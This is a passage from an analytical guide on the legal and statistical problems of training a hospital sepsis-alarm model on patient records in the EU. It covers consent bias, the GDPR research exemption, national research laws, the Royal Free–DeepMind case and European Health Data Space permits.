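Retraining is harder once the alarm is in use, because doctors act on it and prevent some of the sepsis it predicts, which makes dangerous signs look harmless in later records. One remedy is a hold-out set, a random sample of patients whom the model does not score and whose records engineers use to train the next version. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that asking these patients for consent would very probably bias the sample and could harm other patients by making their scores less accurate. It bases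 this prediction on reasoning rather than an experiment. Leaving patients without an alarm also puts them at risk, whether or not they consent.

### What reweighting and recruitment can repair

Reweighting makes each record count in proportion to the number of patients it stands for. In the worked example, half of the minority consented, so each of their records gets a weight of 2. The other patients' records each get a weight of about 1.38. This restores the overall sepsis rate to 4.4%, but the model still has only 800 minority cases to learn from, and the margin of error in validation does not shrink.

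The method also works only if sepsis has no effect on consent within each group. Suppose instead that 30% of minority patients with sepsis consent, and 52% of those without it. The minority still supplies about 10,000 records, but only 480 are sepsis cases, so its measured sepsis rate is 4.8% instead of 8%, and doubling every record doesn't change that rate.

The error carries over to individual predictions. If consent depends only on whether the patient had sepsis, then:

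odds of sepsis in the data = true odds × (consent rate with sepsis ÷ consent rate without sepsis)

A minority patient with a true risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 30/52 gives 0.144, or a risk of about 13%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 15%.

In *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) studied the charts of 2,202 men having a first prostate biopsy at a US veterans' hospital. They had permission to use the charts whether or not the men had signed up for a related study. Of the 56% who had given written consent to that study, 58% had cancer, compared with 69% of the others. The two groups had much the same racial make-up, so reweighting by race would have corrected almost none of this difference. After the researchers adjusted for age, race, blood test results and other clinical signs, the odds of cancer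 among the men who consented were still 0.41 times those of the others. Consent to the use of records alone might produce a smaller difference, because these men were agreeing to give blood and fill in questionnaires.

This result is hard to reconcile with *Does consent bias research?*, which argues that claims about consent bias are overstated and that common statistical methods can usually account for it. Those methods work when the records contain whatever made people refuse, but often nobody knows whether the records do.

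Kho and colleagues suggest collecting a few key facts about everyone eligible, comparing those who consent with those who do not, and adjusting recruitment accordingly. In the EU, that comparison would use health data about people who had not consented, so it would need its own legal basis and Article 9 exception. The separate permission for bias tests is narrow. The hospital group can make a cruder check with totals it already publishes. If 6% of its inpatients had sepsis last year but only 4% of the consenting ones did, sicker patients are underrepresented. The group could then correct the average risk, but it would not know which kinds of patient it lacked.

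Unlike reweighting, targeted recruitment can add new records. If the group raised consent in the minority from 50% to the 72% found among everyone else, it would gain about 4,400 records and, if the new recruits were typical, 350 sepsis cases. It could translate the form, have staff explain it in person, and send one reminder, but staff must still accept refusals.

Changing the recruitment method can replace one bias with another. In the first phase of a Canadian stroke register, the patients who took part were younger than those who did not. After the organisers changed how they recruited patients, the age difference disappeared, but women became less likely than men to take part.

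### Whether to stop asking

Many researchers conclude that studies of existing records should not depend on consent. Kho et al. and Zheng et al. want ethics boards to waive the requirement for low-risk work. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a review of the ethics literature, lists selection bias among the reasons that authors accept for not asking. The Dutch code of conduct for health research normally requires consent but allows an exception if asking would produce a low or selective response that researchers cannot correct for, provided that the research serves the public interest and patients have not objected.

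*Let's get the best quality research we can*, published in 2013, describes British discussion groups in which everyone would have let researchers review their records if asked. Participants were evenly split on whether researchers should use the records without asking, but after learning about selection bias, some preferred that researchers not ask. This argument against asking carries weight for the sepsis alarm because the patients missing from the data are the ones most likely to be harmed by the alarm's mistakes.

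Low consent can also be a sign of distrust, which is risky for a hospital to ignore. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* that opt-outs in England rose by about 60,000 in four months. The minister, James Frith, told MPs he was worried about mistrust of Palantir, the American company behind a national health data platform. The increase is only about 0.1% of the population, and he attributed it to media interest. But in the May 2026 poll, 41% of people who remembered news about Palantir said it had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out.

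medConfidential (2026), a British privacy campaign, denies that opt-outs have damaged research. It recalls that England's cancer registry predicted catastrophe for its dataset, which did not follow. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group complains that AI projects have "worked around" patients' choices. Its point about the registry is fair, but a lack of reported damage proves little, since, as Tazare and colleagues point out, researchers cannot see the records that are missing.

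People who opt out do not always oppose the use of their data. Understanding Patient Data found that respondents from ethnic minorities were more supportive of several uses of patient data than other respondents, but more likely to say that they had opted out. They may care more about controlling their records than about keeping them out of research.

The best way to resolve this disagreement is to treat silence and refusal differently. Most of the missing patients in Geneva had not refused, and nobody knows what they wanted. A law that permits the use unless people object, as the European Health Data Space does for secondary use, would add most of them to the data while still excluding anyone who objects. Overriding refusals is much harder to defend, and in Geneva it would have added only 6% of patients.

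The hospital group cannot make this choice on statistical grounds alone, because a biased sample does not create an Article 9 exception. If it finds no law that covers the training, it should train on the records of those who agreed and tell the doctors who use the alarm how uncertain the alarm's accuracy is for the minority.

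## Relying on the scientific research exemption

Asking for consent leaves out patients who never reply, so the hospital group has a strong reason to look for a law that lets it train on their records without asking. The obvious candidate is the GDPR's research exemption, which consists of several rules in different articles. For health data, the group has to satisfy all of them.

### How the rules fit together

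Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. The same provision presumes that scientific research is compatible if the controller follows Article 89. The group collected blood results to treat patients, so it would have to apply the test in Article 6(4) before using them for most other purposes, but not for research. That test covers the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for patients.

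Reusing personal data for scientific research still requires a legal basis. The EDPB accepts that the original basis can often cover the research too if that basis was public interest or legitimate interest. This is less likely if the basis was consent or a legal obligation, because the new purpose may go beyond what the person agreed to or what the law requires.

The group also needs an Article 9 exception that fits the research. The healthcare exception it relies on to treat patients does not automatically cover a study. The EDPB says that a controller relying on the presumption must still work out which exception applies to the new use.

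In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. It later wants to use the posts to build a spelling app for a second research project. The institute skips the compatibility test and proceeds on the basis of legitimate interest. If it had collected the dialect speakers' medical records instead, those two steps would not have given it an Article 9 exception, and the second project would have been unlawful.

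The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) applies only if an EU or national law provides for it, and that law must be proportionate to its aim and include specific measures to protect people. If no such law covers the sepsis study, the ban on processing the data still applies, however good the protocol is, and the group needs another exception, such as explicit consent.

Article 89 requires safeguards whatever the legal basis. Researchers must use anonymous data if it is adequate for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data where possible. The sepsis study must follow each patient's readings over several days, so it will probably need pseudonymised records. The EDPB suggests further safeguards, including ethical oversight, confidentiality duties, an unconditional right to object, and a secure environment in which researchers can analyse records but not download them. For genetic and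 biometric data, it also recommends especially strict limits on purpose and access, partly because such data can reveal facts about relatives.

Following the safeguards in the national law may not be enough. The EDPB expects controllers to add their own when a project creates risks that lawmakers did not anticipate. Many research laws date from before hospitals trained neural networks, so lawmakers may not have considered that a model can memorise a patient's record.

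The exemption also lets the group keep records for future research after the original purpose has ended. The group must name at least an area of research, have reasonably foreseeable projects in mind and regularly review whether it still needs the data. Keeping 200,000 charts for unspecified "research" would not qualify. Patients can object to research on their data, but the controller may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. In the EDPB's view, such research can include work by a company whose own interest coincides with a public one.

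### What counts as scientific research

The GDPR does not define scientific research. Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB adds that the term has a single meaning throughout the EU and covers only work that is genuinely scientific. Its draft guidelines list six factors:

- **Method.** The team works systematically, for example by testing a hypothesis under a research plan. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
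- **Ethics.** The work follows the ethical standards of its field.
- **Verifiability.** Others can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally after peer review. The team shares its results, within limits such as trade secrets.
- **Independence.** The team chooses its own questions and methods and is free to publish. Its members are qualified researchers, or qualified researchers supervise them.
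- **Objective.** The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also serve commercial interests.
- **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A controller can presume that a project meeting all six factors is scientific research. A project that meets only some may still qualify, but the controller has to justify this, and the case becomes weaker with each missing factor.

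The EDPB illustrates the factors with an imaginary start-up that develops generative AI and wants to study bias in such models. It forms a research group with a university faculty and applies to a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. The university's ethics board reviews the plan, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The project counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. However, the project was a study of bias, so the example does not establish that training a model for sale is research in itself.

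In a contrasting example, a retailer analyses its online customers' purchases and visits to plan its marketing. Its marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results, and the only aim is to sell more. The EDPB concludes that this is not scientific research. The retailer might use the same statistical methods as the start-up, so sophisticated methods alone do not make a project scientific.

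### Three stages of the sepsis alarm

Suppose the group first runs a study with university researchers, comparing the alarm with the warning score nurses already use. The software company then turns the model into a product by adapting it to other hospitals' record systems, choosing an alarm threshold and preparing the documents for regulators. Once the product is on sale, engineers retrain it every quarter. The table applies the six factors to each stage.

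| Factor | Published study | Product development | Quarterly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A protocol tests a hypothesis. | Some tests have a hypothesis, but much of the work is engineering. | Engineers repeat a fixed routine. |
| Ethics | A committee approves the protocol. | This depends on whether the company seeks review. | Usually nobody seeks review. |
| Verifiability | A paper reports the methods and results. | The company may keep the results secret. | The results go into an internal quality report. |
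| Independence | Researchers choose the methods and may publish. | The product plan determines the questions. | Contracts with customers determine the schedule. |
| Objective | Better knowledge of how to predict sepsis | A saleable product, perhaps with some wider knowledge | Continued accuracy of one product |
| Contribution | Evidence on whether the alarm beats the existing score | Possible, for example if the team tests the model on a new population | Little or none |

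The study meets all six factors. It would still meet them if the company paid for it, as long as the company could not block an unwelcome result.

Quarterly retraining fails nearly all of the factors. One factor is a contribution to both general knowledge and society's wellbeing, and nobody outside the company and its customers learns anything from the ninth update of a product. The group could correctly argue that an accurate alarm saves lives and so serves society's wellbeing, but that isn't enough to make retraining research, because routine work such as cleaning the wards does the same.

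The exemption becomes doubtful during product development, because the same engineers may use the same records for both scientific and commercial work. Recital 159 mentions technological development, so a company has a serious argument that the exemption applies. But it has to show that the work is scientific, which is difficult if it chooses its research questions to fit the product plan and keeps the results secret.

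The safest approach is to separate the research from the rest of the work. Testing whether a model trained in city hospitals also works in rural ones could be a separate study with its own protocol and publication, but choosing a threshold that produces fewer false alarms for a particular customer could not. Similarly, under the EDPB's approach, preparatory work such as extracting and labelling records can share the research status of the project it supports only if that work has a clear scientific objective.

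Some retraining could also be research. For example, the group might publish a study of how quickly sepsis models lose accuracy, comparing quarterly with yearly updates. The updates needed for the study would count as research, but routine updates after it ended would not, even if the company published a paper about its product every year.

Research status does not prevent anyone from selling the results. The company could use the study's findings in its product, and possibly the model itself if it contains no personal data. But the research exemption would not cover further training on the patients' records for the product.

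### Four national research laws

Genuine research on health data still needs a law that permits it. The EDPB lists examples of laws intended to meet Article 9(2)(j): provisions from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, and one from the European Health Data Space. It has not reviewed any of them, so being listed does not prove that a law meets the GDPR's requirements. The laws of Germany, Denmark, Italy and France show how much the conditions differ.

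| Law | Who may rely on it | Main condition | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Federal Data Protection Act, section 27 | Companies, other private bodies and federal public bodies | The controller's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. | None under section 27 itself |
| Denmark, Data Protection Act, section 10 | Public and private bodies | Research or statistics of significant importance to society is the only purpose. | None for the use itself, but the data protection authority must authorise some disclosures |
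| Italy, Privacy Code, section 110 | Public and private bodies doing medical, biomedical or epidemiological research | A law or national health research programme covers the study, or informing patients is impossible, disproportionate or seriously harmful to the research. | An ethics committee's favourable opinion if the study relies on the difficulty of informing patients |
| France, Data Protection Act, article 44(6) and the chapter on health data | Public research bodies under article 44(6), and public or private bodies under the health chapter | The research serves the public interest. | The data protection authority's opinion under article 44(6). Health research must follow one of its standard methodologies or obtain its authorisation. |

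Section 27 of the German act is the most open to companies. It allows research on special-category data without consent if the data is necessary for the research and the controller passes the balancing test in the table. The controller makes this assessment itself and must defend it if an authority asks. It must also anonymise the data as soon as the research allows and store identifying details separately until then. A published sepsis study on coded records has a good chance of passing the test. A company that mainly wants a better product would struggle to show that its interests substantially outweigh those of 200,000 patients.

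German laws other than Section 27 also matter. Hospitals run by one of the sixteen federal states usually come under that state's data protection and hospital laws. Doctors' professional rules also generally require them to consult an ethics committee before doing research on identifiable patient data.

Danish law separates research from product work more strictly. Research or statistics must be the only purpose, and a controller may not later use the data for anything else. A Danish hospital could therefore train and test the alarm in a study, but could not use the study's dataset to maintain the product. The controller needs the authority's permission to disclose data to a third party if the data will leave the GDPR's territorial scope, if biological material is involved, or if a scientific journal will publish the data. Obtaining patient records for a study usually requires separate approval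 under health or research ethics law.

In Italy, researchers normally need consent. A study under a law or a national health research programme does not need it if the controller carries out and publishes an impact assessment. Otherwise, section 110 mainly exempts researchers who cannot reach patients, for instance because the patients have died or moved away. Until 2024, these researchers also had to consult the data protection authority before starting. Parliament replaced that requirement with safeguards that the authority sets in general rules.

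France relies more on standard procedures. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, publishes methodologies for common types of health research. If a project fits one, the hospital or company declares that it complies and can begin, though some methodologies also require a committee's opinion. Other projects need the CNIL's authorisation, which comes after an expert committee gives an opinion. Care teams can avoid these formalities when they study their own patients and only they will use the study, but a project with an outside software company would not qualify.

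### A study in several countries

Suppose the group runs the sepsis study with partner hospitals in all four countries. The hospitals can use the same protocol, but each needs a different legal file. The German hospital documents how it balanced the interests, the Danish one obtains approval to take data from patient records, and the French one declares compliance with a CNIL methodology or applies for authorisation. Unless a law or national programme covers the study, the Italian hospital has to seek consent from the patients it can reach and exclude those who refuse or do not answer.

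Only the Italian part of the combined dataset would therefore have the gaps that consent creates. If the model performed worse on Italian patients, researchers would struggle to tell whether the cause was medical or legal. They should record how each hospital selected its patients and report the model's accuracy for each country separately.

The GDPR does not specify which country's research law applies when a controller in one country uses records from another. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) describes the background to the EDPB's draft as "years of fragmented national approaches". The draft can do little about this because it does not cover national research laws. A cautious consortium would have each hospital check its own country's law, then apply the strictest limit on later use to any pooled data. If one hospital's records may be used only for research, the consortium should not train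 a commercial version of the model on the pool.

The hospitals could also use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own servers and sends only the updated weights to a coordinator, who combines them. This avoids moving patient records across borders, but each hospital still uses health data for training and needs its own exception.

### Company research and AI training

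Industry considers the six factors too strict. CIPL argues that several of them, including peer review, independence and a contribution to society's wellbeing, are absent from EU legislation's definitions of research. It cites a 2016 directive that defines research as creative, systematic work to increase knowledge and devise new applications, without requiring ethical approval or independence from industry. But that directive governs the admission of foreign researchers and students, where a loose definition does less harm than in a law that lets someone use patients' records without consent.

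CIPL is more convincing about how companies work. Company researchers often follow a product plan and share what they learn through patents, industry benchmarks and conference talks. CIPL asks the EDPB to explain how such work can meet the factors, and complains that no example clearly shows a company's own researchers meeting them. The draft's example of a drug company that hires qualified researchers to run a clinical trial comes close. The complaint is fairer for AI, because the imaginary start-up brings in its qualified researchers through a university. The example doesn't show whether a start-up without such a partner would meet the factors.

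CIPL also fears that authorities will treat the six factors as compulsory. The draft does not make them compulsory, but a hospital's legal department might, because the hospital can presume that a project meeting all six is research but has to argue the case for any other project.

Critics of the AI industry have the opposite worry. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that a wider definition of research could let companies present commercial reuse of data, including AI development, as research. Companies would then face looser rules on reusing data for new purposes, storing it and informing people about its use. EDRi also rejects the idea that training is a separate purpose, because developers train systems in order to deploy them. On that view, a company that retrains its commercial sepsis alarm does so to sell it, even if the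 method looks scientific.

This danger is greatest for ordinary personal data, where a company that calls its work research can skip the compatibility test and needs only a legal basis such as legitimate interest. For health data, the requirement of a specific law gives patients more protection, though how much more depends on the country. Germany's Section 27 is open to any private body doing scientific research, so a wider EU definition of research would probably widen it too, leaving the balancing test as the main limit. In Denmark, a company would still have to show that research was its only purpose.

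The six factors are a reasonable answer to both sides. They let companies do research for profit but require them to accept outside scrutiny, which is a fair condition for using patients' records without consent. The final guidelines would be more useful with an example of a company training a medical model, because developers are most likely to disagree with the authorities about such cases.

### The definition in the Digital Omnibus

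The EU's lawmakers may settle part of this dispute before the EDPB does. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the definition the Commission proposed in November 2025, which begins with "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The work must also add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards, but it may serve a commercial interest. The definition closely matches three of the EDPB's factors and leaves out method, verifiability and independence. A company that developed a new kind of sepsis model and published nothing would have a better chance of qualifying under this text than under the draft guidelines.

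National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were wary of the definition and deleted it in their first compromise text, a change EDRi welcomed. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position of 22 June, included an explanatory recital that describes research as autonomous and independent. Under the recital, companies can carry out research and use the results commercially, but the controller should justify case by case why its work counts as research. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a blog post from the same month, criticised the shift of much of the planned GDPR reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which are not binding in the way a law's articles are.

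The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). In its November statement, Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomed the progress in the Council's position. The association also proposed further changes to the definition, which suggests that the agreed text again contains one.

The European Parliament is divided over how to define research. Its two lead negotiators on the file, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's definition largely unchanged in their joint draft report of June 2026. Wyber reports that they have since proposed competing versions. Salla's follows the OECD's definition of research and development, while Kaljurand's limits research to autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence on commercial interests. Other members want to state that developing,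 training and testing AI can be research if it meets the general conditions. Some on the far left and far right want to exclude AI development altogether, and others would delete the definition.

Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, prefers a clear definition because without one, courts and authorities would have to decide case by case what counts as scientific research. That is a good reason to have a definition, but one that mentions AI training without distinguishing studies from product maintenance would leave the hardest cases unresolved.

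White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council and Parliament can begin negotiations only once Parliament has agreed its position. Negotiations had not begun by late November. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely.

The EDPB's guidelines are also unfinished. DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the EDPB first announced them in 2021. If the Omnibus adds a definition of scientific research before the guidelines are finished, the EDPB will have to adapt its factors to that definition.

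The choice of definition may matter little for the sepsis study. A project with a protocol, ethical approval, independent researchers and a published paper would satisfy almost every version under discussion, except one that excludes AI development completely. The choice matters more for product development. Even under the widest definition, Article 9(2)(j) would still require a law.

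## Using health records under public-interest laws

The research exemption can cover a published study of the sepsis alarm, but probably not the quarterly retraining that follows. Article 9(2) contains three more exceptions that do not depend on patients' consent: (h) for care and the management of health services, (i) for public health, and (g) for substantial public interest. To rely on one of them, a controller needs an EU or national law that covers the use or, under (h) only, a contract with a health professional, even if its model would do good.

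### Care, public health and substantial public interest

Article 9(2)(h) covers preventive medicine, diagnosis, treatment, social care and the management of health services. Recital 53 gives quality control and supervision of the health system as examples of management. Article 9(3) requires the person who handles the data, or who is responsible for its handling, to be bound by a duty of secrecy. A hospital meets this condition easily, and a software company can meet it if its staff are under such a duty.

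Article 9(2)(i) covers public interests such as protecting against epidemics and keeping care, medicines and medical devices safe. It could help the maker of the sepsis alarm, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor how their devices perform after sale. That duty is a good argument for examining cases the alarm missed, but a weaker one for copying whole patient histories to train a better version. This is because Article 9(2)(i) requires a law with specific measures to protect patients, and a general duty to monitor a device contains few such measures.

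Article 9(2)(g) covers the widest range of subjects but sets demanding conditions. The law authorising the use of the data must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. Preventing deaths from sepsis is clearly a substantial public interest, but lawmakers have to decide that it justifies using the records. A statute that only tells hospitals to improve their services would probably not be enough.

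The EDPB accepts that private companies can use the public-interest legal basis in Article 6 for research if the relevant law covers their activities. Few laws cover the activities of a company developing a product.

### Training on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can reasonably argue that some model training is part of running its services. For example, it might train a sepsis alarm on records its own staff made, keep the data inside the hospital, and use the alarm on the same wards. Few people would object if the hospital reviewed last year's sepsis deaths to find out what staff had missed, and fitting a logistic regression to the same charts is a more systematic way to learn from them.

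The strict reading of "necessary" is still the difficulty, since a patient's own care does not depend on the training. The European Health Data Space regulation also separates this kind of learning from care, classing the use of "the electronic health data of other natural persons" to improve care as secondary use.

National law can settle the question. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets healthcare providers reuse records they already hold for quality assurance, patient safety, research and statistics, but generally forbids them to share the data with third parties. A German hospital could therefore argue that retraining its own alarm is quality assurance. Without such a law, the answer depends on how far the work goes beyond care. The classification in the following table is an interpretation, and each "yes" assumes that a health law or a professional's contract supports the use.

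| Use of the hospital group's records | Does Article 9(2)(h) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Running the alarm for a current patient | Yes, because it helps to diagnose that patient. |
| Checking how many cases the alarm missed last quarter | Very probably, as quality control. |
| Changing the alarm threshold on one ward | Probably, because staff are adjusting a tool they use for care. |
| Retraining the model for the group's own wards | Arguable, and much safer under a law that expressly allows it. |
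| Training a product for a company to sell | No, because selling software is not part of the group's care or management. |

The answer depends on whose purpose the training serves, which ownership of the model does not settle by itself. The group could hire the software company as a processor, train an alarm for its own wards and let the company keep the intellectual property, provided the model contains no personal data. But if the group needs 50,000 records for its own alarm and the company asks for all 200,000 so that the model will work in other hospitals, the extra 150,000 serve the company's product. The company is the controller for that use, and it has no patients of its own whose care could justify it.

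### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust tested the limits of the care argument by agreeing to share records with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The two organisations were developing Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood tests and did not use machine learning.

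The trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, including up to five years of history. Most of these patients were not being treated for kidney injury. The public learned the scale of the transfer in April 2016, when *New Scientist* published the agreement.

The trust argued that it had patients' implied consent, which under British rules lets staff treating a patient share information for direct care without asking each time. In early 2017 the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, who advises the government on patient confidentiality, rejected this argument. The trust had transferred the records to test the app, and she did not think testing counted as direct care, even if the finished app would be used for it.

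The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It found that the trust had told patients too little, that patients would not have expected this use, and that the trust had not shown it needed 1.6 million records for testing. The ruling was against the trust because DeepMind was only a processor. The ICO imposed no fine, but required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for any further tests, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams at that time was lawful.

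A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected. The High Court ended the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024, because the patients' circumstances differed too much for one claim to cover them all.

The case predates the GDPR, but it makes the care exception harder to rely on for training a model. Streams was a simple tool meant for the trust's own wards, and even testing it did not count as care. Training a new model on everyone's records is further removed from treating patients.

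### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). It gives patients better access to their own records, and its Chapter IV covers secondary use. The regulation mentions algorithms, and from March 2029 developers will be able to apply under it for patients' records. Each country must set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use records and for what purposes.

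According to recital 52, the regulation provides the safeguards that Article 9(2)(g) to (j) of the GDPR requires, so an applicant does not need to find a national research law. The applicant must still show a legal basis under Article 6, which for a company will usually be legitimate interest. Countries can no longer require patients' consent for this route, though they may set stricter rules for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

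Article 53 lists the permitted purposes and reserves public health, policymaking and official statistics for public bodies. Companies can apply to use health records for teaching, improving care and scientific research, which expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must contribute to public health or the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors.

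Recital 61 also counts the "further development of existing algorithms and products" as an activity related to research. That wording gives quarterly retraining of the sepsis alarm a much better chance of qualifying as research under the EHDS than under the EDPB's six factors, nearly all of which it fails. But recitals are not binding, and an access body could refuse a company that cannot explain how the ninth update makes care better or safer.

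Article 54 prohibits some uses altogether:

- decisions that harm people or groups on the basis of their health data
- decisions about job offers, and worse terms for insurance, credit or other services
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco or products designed to be addictive
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law

An insurer could not get a permit to train a model that sets premiums. The law is less clear about a company that trains a model for hospitals and later sells it to an insurer. The prohibition covers processing health data obtained under a permit, and a model that contains no personal data may fall outside it. An access body that foresees this risk can add a condition to the permit to address it.

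### From application to results

Suppose the software company wants to train its next alarm on records from hospitals in three countries. It would go through these steps:

1. **Finding the data.** The company searches the national catalogues, in which hospitals and other data holders must describe their datasets.
2. **Applying.** It files a single application for all three countries. This names everyone who will see the data and explains the purpose, the expected benefit, the records and period needed, and the safeguards. If anonymous data would not be enough, the company has to justify using pseudonymised data.
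3. **Getting a decision.** Each access body decides for its own country within three months of receiving a complete application. It can extend this by three months.
4. **Collecting the records.** The hospitals have three months to supply the data, which the access body can also extend by three.
5. **Opening the data.** The access body normally has two months to make the data available in a secure processing environment, from which the company cannot download patients' records.
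6. **Taking out results.** The access body checks every download, and the company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing the work.

Steps 3 to 5 can take eight months, or fourteen with both extensions. A hospital can ask its country to designate it as a trusted data holder. With that status, it can assess applications for its own data and recommend a decision, but the access body still decides.

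Inside the secure environment, the company is the controller and the access body is its processor, so the company still has duties under the GDPR after its application is approved. If the company takes out personal data or tries to identify patients, the access body can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and exclude it from the EHDS for up to five years.

As a data holder, the hospital group must supply the records when an access body grants a permit, even if the applicant makes a competing alarm. TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that prepares guidance on the EHDS, says a holder should extract data only for the patients and variables the permit specifies.

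The group does not have to use the EHDS for its own projects. Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues (2025) confirm in *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* that existing ways of accessing data remain available, each under its own rules. The group could continue to train on records covered by consent or a national law.

### When each kind of data becomes available

The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and applies in general from 26 March 2027, but access for secondary use starts later. The European Union set two dates for it:

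| Kind of data | Available from |
|---|---|
| Electronic health records | 26 March 2029 |
| Prescription, billing and reimbursement data | 26 March 2029 |
| Data from medical devices and wellness apps | 26 March 2029 |
| Disease, death, medicine and device registries | 26 March 2029 |
| Health data from biobanks | 26 March 2029 |
| Human genetic, epigenomic and genomic data | 26 March 2031 |
| Other molecular data, such as protein measurements | 26 March 2031 |
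| Data from clinical trials and studies | 26 March 2031 |
| Research cohorts and health surveys, after first publication | 26 March 2031 |
| Social, environmental and behavioural factors that affect health | 26 March 2031 |

Some data fit more than one row. A genetic test result in a patient's chart belongs to a health record and is also genetic data, and a biobank may hold genomes alongside diagnoses. The regulation does not expressly resolve the overlap. A developer should plan for 2031, because applying the earlier date would defeat the purpose of setting a later one for genetic data. Even after that date, a country's stricter rules for genetic data may apply.

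Laboratory results and scans join the cross-border system for treating patients only in 2031, but results held in electronic health records become available for secondary use in 2029. The sepsis company would therefore not have to wait until 2031 for blood tests.

### How far countries have prepared

Member States have until 26 March 2027 to tell the Commission which access bodies they have chosen. Some are extending systems they already run. Finland's national permit authority for health data predates the EHDS, and France has its Health Data Hub. The *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI* contrasts Finland's centralised secure processing with Sweden's decentralised approach, in which environments can operate without new state-owned data stores. The Dutch Ministry of Health describes a four-year programme to build an access body and its digital systems.

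The detailed EU rules are also incomplete. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) set out in April how the board that coordinates the EHDS will work. Digital Policy Alert records a consultation on dataset descriptions that ended in May, and Europalov, a Norwegian register of EU legislation, lists one on the cross-border network that ended on 29 September 2026. The Commission must also adopt application templates and technical requirements for secure environments by 26 March 2027. Until it does, a company planning a project for 2029 cannot know exactly which tools it will have.

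### Opting out under Article 71

Patients can opt out of secondary use under the EHDS at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards. If an access body issues a company a ten-year permit in June 2029 and a patient opts out in January 2030, the company may keep using her record under that permit until June 2039. If she had instead given consent and withdrawn it on the day she opted out, the company would have had to stop at once.

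This rule keeps datasets stable, which helps researchers reproduce results. It disadvantages a patient who first learns of the EHDS from news about a project that already has a permit. She may still be able to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, but the company sees only a code in place of her name, so the access body would have to help find her record.

An opt-out also has no effect on data in which nobody can identify the patient. Countries may let public health bodies, and others acting for them, use the records of people who opted out, but a company working on its own product would not qualify. The applicant must need the data for a listed public purpose or for research of important public interest, and must have no other timely and effective way to get them.

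### Retraining under a permit

A permit can last as long as the project needs, up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The secure environment must delete the data within six months of expiry. The access body may keep the formula for building the dataset, but the company can no longer retrain the model on the records. If the company expects regulators to ask later how it trained the alarm, it should export any anonymous evidence it will need before it loses access.

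Ten years would allow 40 quarterly rounds of retraining on the same records. But retraining is mainly useful because it adds recent patients, and the permit specifies which data the company may use. If it covers admissions from 2024 to 2028, the company needs an amendment before it can add those from 2029. Public bodies can state in their application how often they need updated data. The regulation has no such provision for companies, but it does not forbid them from describing regular updates. The sepsis company should therefore request quarterly additions in its first application and find out whether the access body will accept them.

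Under a permit, the company needs an amendment to predict kidney failure or add chest X-rays, changes that would require new consent in a project based on consent. It also needs an amendment to bring in records it already holds because, as Schlünder and colleagues stress, the permit must expressly authorise any linking of EHDS data with other data. If the company replaces an engineer, it only has to notify the access body of the change to the list of people with access.

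It is unclear how opt-outs apply when a permit is amended. Article 71 protects uses under permits issued before a patient opted out, but does not address a later amendment or extension. If the company adds the 2029 admissions through an amendment in 2030, the access body should leave out the new records of anyone who has opted out by then. Otherwise, a company could avoid later opt-outs by amending an old permit instead of applying for a new one.

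### Whether a trained model may leave

The company's alarm is useful only if the company can take it out of the secure environment and run it in hospitals. Article 73 allows users to download only non-personal data and requires the access body to check each download. The regulation does not specifically address the export of trained models, but lawmakers evidently expected some exports, because access bodies must report the number of AI applications developed with EHDS data. A user may therefore export a model if it contains no personal data, but checking this requires separate tests.

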